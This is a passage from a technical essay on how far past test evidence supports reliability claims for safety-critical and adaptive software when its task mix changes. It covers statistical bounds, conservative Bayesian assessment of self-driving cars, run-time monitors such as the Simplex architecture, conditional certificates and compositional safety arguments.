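Under a contract, old tests count in full if the new use meets its terms and not at all otherwise. But many changes of use are mild. An operator might install a reactor trip system at a plant where pump failures are more common, or mechanics might start asking their log-summarising model about engines more often and about cabin fittings less. The software and the kinds of demand stay the same, but the proportions change, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) changes with them. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence the old tests still provide in such cases.

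### A bound for a changed mix

Bishop and Povyakalo published the main result in 2017. Testers first sort the possible demands into classes that don't overlap, such as pump failures and losses of coolant. They run nᵢ tests on class *i* and see no failures. If the program fails on a fraction fᵢ of the demands in class *i*, its probability of passing every test is

(1 − f₁)^n₁ × (1 − f₂)^n₂ × …

At confidence 1 − α, the results rule out any combination of failure rates for which this probability is below α. Since (1 − f)^n is never greater than e^(−nf), every combination that remains also satisfies

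n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget. At 95% confidence it is about 3.0, and the worst case is the way of spending it that does most damage in the new mix. If pᵢ is the future share of class *i*, each unit of budget spent on that class adds pᵢ/nᵢ to the pfd. The worst case therefore spends everything on the class with the highest ratio:

pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

When the future task mix matches the test mix, every ratio equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the usual bound for a run with no failures.

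The formula assumes that the worst class had at least ln(1/α) tests, or three at 95% confidence and five at 99%. With fewer, that class would reach a failure rate of 100% before using up the budget. The rest of the budget would then go to the next-worst class, and the formula would be too pessimistic.

### Five classes and 3,000 tests

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the testers run 3,000 tests in proportion to the expected mix, and the 95% bound is about 0.001. Then 10% of all demands move from class 5 to class 3, which had only six tests.

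| Class | Tests | Expected share | New share | New share ÷ tests × 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

The simple formula gives a bound of 0.051, but it is loose for a class with so few tests. The exact calculation gives 0.102 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), or 0.040. That is 40 times the original bound, although the program hasn't changed and nobody has seen it fail. The program may well be fine on class 3, but six passes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 39%. For the new mix, the 3,000 tests give about the same bound as 75 passing tests drawn from that mix.

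Averaging over the classes would hide the problem. Bishop and Povyakalo show that Ehrenberger's earlier formula of this kind gives a bound well below the true one for this example.

Restoring the bound takes fairly few extra tests if the engineers know which class will grow. With 300 more tests on class 3, the bound for the new mix returns to 0.001. If they know only that some class may gain 10 percentage points, the worst case is class 1, because its share could rise to 17.8% and it has only 234 tests. The bound is then about 0.0023. (The paper's table gives 0.0022, but the formula and the paper's own scale factor of 2.3 both give 0.0023.) Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, restores the original bound whichever class gains the 10 points.

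Protecting rare classes takes even fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 50 very infrequent classes in a programme of 4,600 tests. Giving each at least five tests adds no more than 250 to the total, and keeps the bound valid as long as none of those classes grows beyond about 0.1% of demands. But engineers who know nothing about the future mix have to allow for any one class making up all of it. Each class then needs about 3,000 tests to support a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, or 15,000 for the five classes.

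This assumes that the demands within a class stay the same. A traffic detector may have passed thousands of tests in the class "glider in daylight", nearly all of them over green fields. If the operator moves to the Alps, the failure rate in that class may change because the background is now snow, even if the class's share of the task mix does not. The bound given by the formula would then stay the same. Splitting the class by background would fix this, but only if somebody suspects that the background matters.

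### A class with no tests

Bishop and Povyakalo don't discuss a class that nobody has tested, but the result follows from their model. Let its future share be p₀. With no tests, its term in the budget is 0 × f₀, so the worst case can raise f₀ to 1 without spending anything. The untested class adds its whole share to the pfd, and the budget is still there to spend on the others:

pfd ≤ p₀ + max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

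where the maximum covers only the tested classes. If 1% of future demands are of an untested kind and the other 99% keep their old proportions, the 95% bound for the example becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. More tests on the other five classes could never bring it below 0.01. A claim of 1 in 1,000 is therefore impossible on this evidence unless the untested share is below 0.1%.

This is a minor obstacle for a task that is merely untested. Thirty tests of the new kind without a failure would bring the bound back to about 0.001, because 0.01/30 equals 1/3,000. An unforeseen task is harder to handle because nobody can write tests for it and p₀ is unknown, though there are ways to estimate the share of unseen tasks.

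The assumption that the program fails on every untested demand is very pessimistic. Engineers seldom believe that a program that handles five kinds of event well will fail completely on a sixth. But the model does not connect one class of demand with another, so anyone who wants to use test results from one class as evidence about another has to justify doing so.

### Counting how often each piece of code runs

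Test results may carry over to a new task mix because different tasks use the same code. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses this overlap to adjust a bound without sorting demands into classes. It builds on an earlier result about faults. After *T* tests, a fault that causes frequent failures has probably been found, and one that causes very rare failures matters little. The worst possible fault has a failure rate between these extremes, and its chance of surviving *T* tests and then causing a failure on the next is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If developers correct each fault as soon as it appears, a program with *N* faults therefore has a failure probability below N/(eT).

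For a new task mix, Bishop multiplies this bound by a scale factor. To get this factor, he divides how often each segment of code will run in the new mix by how often it ran in the tests, then averages these ratios, weighting each segment by its length.

His example has three segments of ten lines each: a root that always runs and two branches, only one of which runs on each test. If the tests use the branches equally and the new mix splits them 99 to 1, the ratios are 1, 1.98 and 0.02. Their average is 1, so the bound doesn't change. If the tests split 99 to 1 and the new mix is even, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often as it did in the tests, and the average rises to 17.2. Testing the branches evenly protects against a later change in either direction.

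The method assumes that each fault sits in one segment, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that failures rise in proportion to how often the faulty segment runs. Bishop admits that the last assumption can be challenged, because new input values could trigger a fault more often even if its segment runs no more often. This objection rules out the method for neural networks. A typical network performs the same multiplications on every image, so all the ratios are 1, and the scale factor would be 1 even for a move from gliders to brain scans.

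### Records from somewhere else

Engineers often have a long record of successful use but no breakdown of it by class. They then argue that the product is "proven in use", meaning that because it has worked well for years elsewhere, it will work here. Railway engineers have a related principle, "globally at least equivalent", for showing that a new system is as safe overall as an existing one.

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report that IEC 61508, the standard that lists the assumptions behind statistical testing, accepts a past record only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think it reasonable to call this requirement too Draconian. Small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so a record from a slightly different setting is still evidence, though weaker.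 In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) similarly complain that assessors of self-driving cars tend either to reuse the whole record or to discard it.

The strict rule has more merit than these critics allow. In the five-class example, moving a tenth of the demands raised the bound 40-fold, even though most people would have called the two settings similar. Refusing an imperfectly matched record is at least safe when there is no method for deciding how much weight to give it.

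The record also has to be the right kind. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Salako and colleagues try to use a record as partial evidence when it doesn't perfectly match the new task mix. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, is easiest to understand by starting with a car in a single city.

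Bayesian statistics start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before any testing. The test results then raise some of these probabilities and lower others. Unlike the confidence bounds used so far, the result is a probability that the claim is true. A full prior is a curve, and nobody has evidence for its exact shape, but an assessor may be able to defend one point on it, such as "I am 90% confident that the developers achieved their goal". Conservative Bayesian inference uses only such statements and, of all the priors consistent with them, uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

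Take a self-driving car. The claim is that it causes a fatal event no more than once in 100 million miles, roughly the average for American drivers. The developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. The worst prior puts that 90% exactly on the goal, since the statement allows nothing worse. It puts the other 10% just above one in 100 million, where the claim is false but the fault is as hard as possible to expose by driving. If *g* is the goal, *b* the claimed rate and θ the assessor's 90%, then after *n* miles without a fatal event the probability that the claim is true is at least

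θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after 75.5 million miles. The ordinary formula, which uses no prior belief, would require about 300 million for a 95% confidence bound. The assessor's 90% belief in the developers therefore replaces about three-quarters of the driving, so the case has to justify that belief as carefully as it would the miles.

Choosing a whole curve for convenience can have a still larger effect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare a flat prior, which makes every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely, with the worst prior that matches it only in the probabilities of three ranges of pfd. To claim a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tests under the flat prior and 46,861 under the worst one. The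 difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve within the three ranges, about which the assessor may have had no evidence.

### When a record from another city helps

Now suppose that the car has already driven in City A and the company wants to use it in City B. The assessor is 90% confident that it meets the developers' goal in each city, and also has some confidence, φ, that City B is no worse for it than City A. Salako and colleagues' formulas then give the number of fatality-free miles that the car must drive in City B to support the claim there at 95%:

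| Fatality-free miles in City A | Miles needed in City B if φ = 95% | Miles needed in City B if φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No record used | 75.5 million | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million | 87 million |
| 100 million | 44 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

The old record can cut the new driving by more than three-quarters at 95%, but it never helps at 80%. The threshold is θ, the assessor's 90% confidence that the car meets its goal.

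If the assessor has a 20% doubt about whether City B is no worse than City A, the whole 10% chance that the car misses its goal in City B can come from cases where City B is worse. Under the worst prior, whenever the car is unsafe in City B, it was almost perfect in City A, so good driving in City A is no evidence against the danger. If the doubt is only 5%, at most half of the 10% can come from such cases. In the other half, the car must have been at least as bad in City A, and hundreds of millions of safe miles there make that very unlikely.

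In the bottom row, ten billion safe miles in City A leave the company needing more driving in City B than it would with no record, which looks absurd. This again happens because the worst prior links being almost perfect in City A with being slightly too dangerous in City B. A car that only just met its goal would have had about a 63% chance of a fatal event in ten billion miles, so such a long clean record makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in City A and, under this prior, too dangerous in City B. The single mile in the second row hurts the company's case in a related way. It rules out a car that always fails in City A, and the worst prior had made some of those cars safe in City B.

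Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody holds such beliefs. They answer that the assessor hasn't stated anything that excludes them. An assessor with evidence that "no worse" holds equally well for good and bad cars can add this as a condition, and one version of it reduces the driving needed over part of the range. They also warn against trying several forms of belief and keeping the one with the best result. This would be easy to do, and a regulator who saw only the final calculation might not notice.

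### Where the confidence in "no worse" comes from

The case now depends on φ. Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for it, including stress testing, in which testers include a higher proportion of difficult demands than the system will meet in service. If wet journeys are harder than dry ones, a car tested on a mix that is half wet should fail less often on one that is one-tenth wet. An assessor can expect this without knowing the failure rate on wet or dry roads.

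People may still have misjudged what the software finds difficult. Rain is hard for human drivers, but a camera might do worse in low sun on a dry road. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They support a φ of 90% by noting that adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. That comparison makes "no worse" more plausible, but it doesn't yield the 90% figure. It also depends on the list of adverse scenarios matching the car's real weaknesses.

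Their calculation also shows that a supposedly guaranteed minimum can easily be wrong. They report a worst-case confidence of about 0.90 for 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, but the 2021 formula gives 0.85 for the same inputs.

A more basic restriction on extending software to new kinds of work is that the "no worse" claim suits only a move to equal or easier conditions. Proposing a repair is harder than summarising a maintenance log, so an assessor could hardly claim with 95% confidence that the language model will fail no more often at repairs than at summaries. Under these formulas, the assessor would then get no credit for the old record, however long it was.

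### Easy stretches and missing details

The calculations so far also assume that each success is independent of the last. In practice, similar demands often arrive together. A car may spend a month in fine weather, and a language model may receive hundreds of similar requests from one workshop. A long record without failures may then reflect only a single period of easy demands.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor a small doubt about whether tests are independent. In the extreme case, every later test repeats the outcome of the first, so a program with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests. With a 5% doubt of this kind, the worst-case confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 rises at first as successful tests accumulate,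 but eventually falls towards zero, because dependence between the tests becomes a better explanation for the successes than a reliable program.

Testing is still useful. The more confident the assessor is before testing, the longer the result stays close to the ordinary calculation. Testers can also reduce the doubt by resetting the system between tests and drawing demands at random, which is much easier for a reactor trip system than for a car on public roads.

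In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), Popov objects to using a single failure rate for a car, because the rate varies with driving conditions. He models the conditions separately, and in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2026) he criticises methods that don't. This brings the Bayesian approach closer to Bishop and Povyakalo's classes, and again requires assessors to list the conditions and estimate how often each occurs.

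Records that lack detail are also a problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that count a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They find that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A company that may want to reuse its record should therefore log the conditions and type of each failure from the start.

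### If the software has changed since the tests

The argument so far assumes that only the task mix has changed. If the software has also retrained itself, the count of tests starts again, as it does after any change to a protection system. Unless an argument links the two versions, every class counts as untested and the bound rises to 1. The results in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper are similarly limited to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work.

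Conservative Bayesian inference can connect the old version's record to the new version, because its formulas also apply when A is the old version and B the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, apply this idea to cars that developers keep improving. The assessor needs some confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. If one retraining in ten has done so, φ is 90%. With the same 90% confidence that each version meets its goal, a φ of 90% is too low for the old record to help.

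Even that history is hard to collect, because developers can't tell whether a retrained car's rate of fatal events has risen from one in a billion miles to two. They can measure whether the car brakes less smoothly or misses more pedestrians in recorded images, but they have to assume that such measures change with the rate of fatal events.

Frequent updates increase the risk of harm. If each of ten updates has an independent 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of them does harm is about 60%. Later improvements might make up for an earlier mistake, but someone would have to argue that they did. For software that learns continuously, an assessor would need an argument about the learning process itself that covers versions that don't yet exist.

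Confidence that the software contains no faults at all could also link the old test results to the new task mix. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) shows how, with such confidence, a record from before a change can strengthen claims when there is little experience after it. This could suit a small, formally verified program, but not a neural network whose developers have already measured and accepted a certain rate of errors.

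The claim that a new system is "no worse" than the old one is strongest when the only change is an added independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only step in to make the system safe, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, so its pfd can't be higher in any task mix. Some doubt remains, since added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe. The argument also covers only the addition of the monitor. If the software behind it retrains, the new version may fail on demands that the old one handled, and the monitor may not catch those failures.

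## The case for moving part of certification into operation

An independent safety monitor can stay the same while the software it monitors changes, so it is a natural starting point for certifying adaptive software. In 2007 Rushby went further and proposed doing part of the certification while the system is in use, which he called just-in-time certification.

### Checking the configuration about to run

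A shared computer can have tens of thousands of possible combinations of program versions. If there were only one, certifiers would check it directly against its requirements. Rushby proposes automating this check and running it when the computer loads its software, on the single combination it is about to use. Only automated calculations can move into operation this way. People still have to decide what counts as a hazard and whether the requirements are right.

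Some checks would continue while the system runs. Suppose an unimportant program shares a critical device with other programs, and each has to follow a fixed sequence of steps when using the device. Engineers could prove in advance that the program follows the sequence, or they could use the same description of the sequence to generate a monitor that blocks any step that violates it. With the monitor, the program could change without anyone having to redo a proof.

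Components that are first connected in operation also need information about how the others will behave. Rushby wants each one to publish a model of its own behaviour, and a weaker model when it is damaged. A sensor, for example, could publish a range instead of a single value. Suppose three altimeters report 990–1,010 feet, 1,000–1,020 feet and 1,200–1,210 feet, and at most one is faulty. At least two of the ranges must contain the true altitude, and only the first two overlap, so it lies between 1,000 and 1,010 feet.

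Rushby suggests that run-time checks could be more credible than the design-time checks they replace. At design time, engineers have to anticipate every state the system could reach, whereas a run-time check has to consider only the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only for a short time ahead. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s, a program checking its next two seconds can ignore a parked lorry 200 metres away.

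This is an advantage, but looking only a short way ahead can be dangerous. An aircraft flying up a narrowing valley may pass every ten-second check until it no longer has room to turn round. Each check therefore has to establish that a safe manoeuvre will still be available at the end of the period. Finding such a manoeuvre can take a lot of computing, so Rushby suggests choosing from prepared strategies or looking for improvements on a safe default.

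The checks also depend on the published models being accurate. Rushby still expects engineers to show at design time that each component behaves as its model describes. If a model overstates how well the brakes work, the check will pass and the car may crash.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, a practical way to protect a system at run time. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by as a backup. A switching rule gives control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. The complex controller can be a neural network that retrains every night, because the safety argument depends on the backup and the switching rule.

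ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes a similar arrangement for aircraft, called run-time assurance. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended the standard to aircraft in general.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the decision to switch and the start of braking. The car needs

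20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The backup must therefore take over at least 44 metres from the obstacle. This assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. But the complex controller is still in charge for those 0.2 seconds, and nobody has verified it, so the monitor should allow for it accelerating. The threshold depends on several assumptions of this kind:

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
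|---|---|
| None | 44 m |
| The car accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 46.5 m |
| The delay is one second | 60 m |
| A wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s² | 84 m |

If the engineers chose 44 metres and the road allowed braking of only 4 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Choosing 84 metres for all conditions would be safer, but on dry roads the backup would often brake when the main controller had plenty of room, and drivers might switch it off.

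The arrangement also limits how much reliability anyone can claim. If nobody has evaluated the complex controller on a new task, a cautious assessor must assume that it will always drive towards the obstacle. The claim then rests entirely on the monitor and the backup. If they fail together on one approach in 1,000, the assessor can claim a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000, but only if that figure holds for the approaches the new task produces. The old test results don't establish this, because the car may now meet obstacles at angles that the testers never tried. A proof covering every angle and speed would establish it.

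### The X-15 and the F-16

An early accident with adaptive flight control shows why this kind of protection is needed. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that climbed almost out of the atmosphere, where its control surfaces had little effect, and then returned to thicker air, where they had a strong effect. The third X-15 had a system that adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly the controls responded to an error.

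On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls of the aircraft Michael Adams was flying. It drifted off its heading near the top of its climb and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a steep dive, but then began to pitch up and down rapidly. The adaptive system failed to lower its gain as the air grew thicker, and the oscillation continued until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. Investigators also attributed the accident to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo.

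That aircraft had already made 64 flights with the system. By the formula for failure-free tests, 64 successes rule out only loss rates above about 7% per flight at 99% confidence. Few of those flights can have included recovery from a high-speed spin. A monitor might have detected the oscillation and switched to a fixed, lower gain, though it would have had little time.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 fighter provides more encouraging evidence. It resembles the Simplex architecture, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The system predicts the path of an emergency pull-up, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and takes over when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to clear the ground. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g. His aircraft dived at over 600 knots until the system rolled it upright and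 pulled it out of the dive.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the aircraft's collision-avoidance system with saving more than ten pilots since the US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. The system didn't need to know what mission the pilots were flying. But a count of rescues doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the dives in which the system should have acted and didn't. The designers also gave preventing collisions a lower priority than doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, so they accepted some missed rescues to reduce unwanted interventions.

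### Safety certificates with conditions

Suppose a farmer connects a baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another, and the baler takes control of the tractor's speed and steering. Each machine may have passed its own safety assessment, but nobody has assessed the pair. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, address this problem. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) presents them as a later development in work that Rushby began.

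Engineers write each machine's certificate in advance as a contract that a computer can evaluate. It lists what the machine can guarantee and under what conditions. *Overture*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes two kinds of check. When machines are connected, a program compares what each one requires with what the others guarantee. During operation, a monitor on each machine combines sensor readings with the other machines' current guarantees to determine which of its own guarantees hold.

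The guide's main example is a demonstrator in which a robot arm picks parts from bins while a person works nearby. A laser scanner monitors the surrounding area, and the robot must be able to stop before an approaching person reaches it. The stopping calculation assumes people approach at 1.6 m/s.

Suppose a scanner covers a zone 2.5 metres deep. The scanner takes 0.095 seconds to react, during which a person covers 0.15 metres. The engineers subtract another 1.18 metres for measurement errors and for the chance that someone reaches in undetected. That leaves 1.17 metres, so the scanner can guarantee the robot 0.73 seconds to stop. If the robot needs 0.9 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.6 from half speed, the certificates allow only half speed.

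This lets a factory change its scanner or robot without recalculating by hand for each pair. But a safety engineer still has to approve the installation, and that approval is another condition in the certificate. The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so one bad reading doesn't change the result. The vote can delay the monitor's response to a real person, and the engineers have to allow for this delay within the time available.

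*Live in ConSerts* describes a tool that generates the monitors' code automatically, and evaluates its feasibility in robot-assisted manufacturing. The evaluation is evidence that the certificates can run on real equipment, but not that they reduce injuries. The machines also need a shared vocabulary, which Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define. If no available guarantee matches a demand, the connection check fails, which is a safe response to an unforeseen combination but doesn't help the farmer who wants to use the baler.

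### ENTRUST

A system using the ENTRUST method reconfigures itself and updates its assurance case to match. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres, using no more than 120 joules. Its controller could switch sensors on or off and choose among 21 speeds, which gave 147 configurations.

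Before deployment, the engineers checked a model of the controller with UPPAAL, a program that explores every state a model can reach. They verified that the controller could not get stuck, and that it would stop the vehicle if it found no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate. During the mission, another tool, PRISM, calculated which configurations met the measurement and energy requirements. The controller chose the best of these and added PRISM's results to the assurance case.

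In one trial, a sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller replaced it with another sensor and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 m/s. If it had kept the old configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements every 10 metres. Calinescu and colleagues also tested a prototype currency-trading system that chose among 64 combinations of outside services, with skipping the trade as its fallback.

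ENTRUST sensibly has engineers verify the fallback in advance for every configuration, and leaves until run time only the claims that depend on current conditions. But the run-time calculations took up to about 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and two seconds for the trading system, which had a two-second limit and so almost no margin. The calculation time also grows exponentially as engineers add sensors or services, so this version suits systems with at most hundreds of configurations. The method assumes that the underlying system and its requirements are correct, and neither trial took place in real operation.

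In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) consider this repeated verification too slow for groups of machines that rearrange themselves freely, such as cooperating robots. They propose writing safety-case modules in advance and having a program reassemble them for each arrangement. Their method assumes that rearranging the basic services doesn't change their safety properties, which is reasonable for a distance sensor that keeps the same role but would fail for a retrained neural network.

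### Adaptive MILS

MILS is a method of building safe and secure systems from separately developed components on partitioned computers. Originally, engineers fixed the partitions and the connections between them before start-up. The EU's CITADEL project developed Adaptive MILS, which lets both change during operation.

*A Model-based Approach to Certification of Adaptive MILS* (Koelemeijer, Araby and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called an evidential tool bus that fills in an assurance case template for each configuration. It gets the evidence from other tools or from people. In a small example with two components, it makes five checks. Two look for certificates of compliance with standards, two establish that each component can't get stuck, and one establishes that the components can't leave each other stuck.

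The evidence has to cover the switch between configurations as well as the configurations themselves. Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues, in *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a news website with one version for up to 5,000 requests a second and another for up to 10,000. The assurance case claims that each version should respond within two seconds under its own load. If the load jumps from 3,000 to 7,000 requests a second, neither claim covers the moments before the site switches versions, so the case needs a separate claim that the site switches within one second.

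The tool bus can build the new case before a change or after it, when the new configuration is already running. Only a case built beforehand can prevent an unsafe change, but one built afterwards can still reveal a problem quickly. Koelemeijer and colleagues call a case built afterwards "just-in-time", which overstates how timely it is.

CITADEL's trial areas were airspace control, process automation and subway transport, according to cyberwatching.eu. Rudina's *The State Monitoring Engine based on Kaspersky Security System* identifies the subway as Prague's. The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Critical Infrastructure Protection using Adaptive MILS*, says that CITADEL's evaluation method automates certification. Koelemeijer and colleagues claim less, leaving human evaluators to judge whether the assumptions are justified. The summary reports successful demonstrations but no failure rates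 or reconfiguration times, so it is weak evidence for relying on the automated cases.

A less ambitious approach uses operating data to detect when a case needs attention. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, proposes recording thresholds in contracts and comparing them with data from service. If a case assumes that a sensor fails at most once in 10,000 hours and engineers record five failures across the fleet in that time, they know which part of the argument to reopen, but only after the failures have happened.

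### Tasks that nobody evaluated

Rushby proposed run-time certification for systems that configure or adapt themselves, and the same approach can apply to new tasks. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) applies it to robots that learn from demonstration. A customer might teach such a robot a job that its makers never considered. The makers can't test that job, but they can set limits on the robot's speed and force near people and have a monitor enforce them. The monitor works the same way whether the robot is stacking cups or packing lamps.

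A monitor doesn't need a list of tasks because it constrains the robot's effects on its surroundings, whatever the task. This is a considerable advantage over contracts, which give no assurance outside their terms, and statistical bounds, which require worst-case assumptions about untested demands. But because the monitor doesn't check the task itself, it gives no assurance that the robot will pack the lamps correctly, and a robot that it stopped every few seconds could be safe but useless.

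The engineers still need a complete list of hazards. If someone teaches the robot to carry a pan of boiling water, it could scald a person without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Listing hazards instead of tasks is often worthwhile, because there are far more jobs a robot arm can do than ways it can injure people. This helps less with a language model, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

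A monitor also needs a hazard it can measure, enough time to act and a safe fallback. The car has all three, because it can measure its distance to the obstacle, switch to the fallback at least 44 metres away and brake. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback must keep it flying.

Advice often lacks all three. Suppose the model that summarises maintenance logs tells a mechanic to tighten a bolt to 50 newton-metres when the correct figure is 30. A program could compare the number with the manufacturer's manual, but it couldn't check a diagnosis that the manual doesn't cover. The overtightened bolt might fail months later, when it is too late to withdraw the advice. Withholding a doubtful answer is safe enough when the aircraft is in a hangar and the mechanic has a manual, but it may not be when a pilot is asking how to restart an engine.

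Other kinds of text raise the same difficulty, but program code is easier to contain. An operating system can prevent a generated program from deleting files or contacting other computers, whatever the program is for, and engineers can often restore an earlier version. But a program that calculates an aircraft's fuel and omits the reserve would break none of those restrictions. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need its own fuel calculation, and engineers could have included one only if they had foreseen the task.

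## Whether sound parts make a sound whole

Even if a monitor, a backup controller and the software they protect each pass their own assessment, someone still has to argue that the assembled system is safe. Engineers disagree about how much of that argument can rest on the separate assessments.

In *Beyond Integration*, Rushby distinguishes two properties that a composed system needs. Composability means that a component keeps its own properties inside the larger system. For example, an air-data program should stay accurate when ten other programs share its computer. Compositionality means that engineers can derive the properties of the whole system from those of its components. They need it to conclude from facts about the air-data program and the autopilot that the aircraft will stay clear of the ground.

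### Interference and physics

Partitioning protects composability on a shared computer, and Rushby reports encouraging anecdotes about joining components on a well-controlled network. Getting car engines from one plant to work with gearboxes from another typically took months, but took only a few hours with the Time-Triggered Architecture, which gives each unit fixed times to transmit. These anecdotes are about effort rather than safety, but they suggest that unintended interactions cause much of the difficulty in joining components.

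Partitioning doesn't help with interactions through the machinery the software controls, such as when engine thrust blows off a thrust reverser's unlatched doors. Rushby proposed including the machinery in compositional proofs, using differential equations to describe its physical behaviour. He thought this was feasible but needed more work. Engineers would still have to know which physical effects to model, because a proof based on a model of thrust that left out the doors would not cover them.

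### Stopping a cascade

Components can also degrade each other through known connections. If the air-data program's altitude becomes less accurate, the autopilot may hold its height less precisely. That may in turn degrade other components, perhaps including the air-data program itself. The number of combinations is also a problem. If ten components can each behave in four ways, from normal to badly degraded, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

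Rushby proposes arranging degraded behaviour in ordered levels, where 0 is normal and higher numbers are worse. Engineers then have to prove, for each component at each level *i*, that the component delivers level *i* or better if its internal faults are no worse than level *i* and every component it interacts with delivers level *i* or better.

Suppose the air-data program loses a sensor and drops to level 1, where its altitude is accurate to within 100 feet instead of 30. The rule allows the autopilot to drop to level 1 in response, but no lower. Otherwise, it might drop to level 2 and pitch the aircraft more sharply, which could disturb the pressure readings and push the air-data program down to level 2 as well. Because every component follows the rule, none can be the first to fall below the level of the worst internal fault, so the cascade stops at that level. Engineers make 40 checks,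 one for each component at each level, instead of examining a million combinations.

The scheme assumes that engineers can rank every kind of degradation on one scale. An altitude reading that is accurate but two seconds late may be fine for cruising but dangerous for landing, and the reverse may be true of a prompt but rough reading. A new task can therefore change the order of the levels even if no component has changed.

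Components also have to assess their own condition correctly. Near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 lost power because fuel was not reaching them. According to Rushby, the aircraft had two fuel-control computers, which compared their health so that the healthier one could send commands over the data bus. Both had faults, and the one ranked healthier could not use the bus, because the ranking did not take that ability into account. Further backups didn't start because the computers had not reported that both had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

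### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 777

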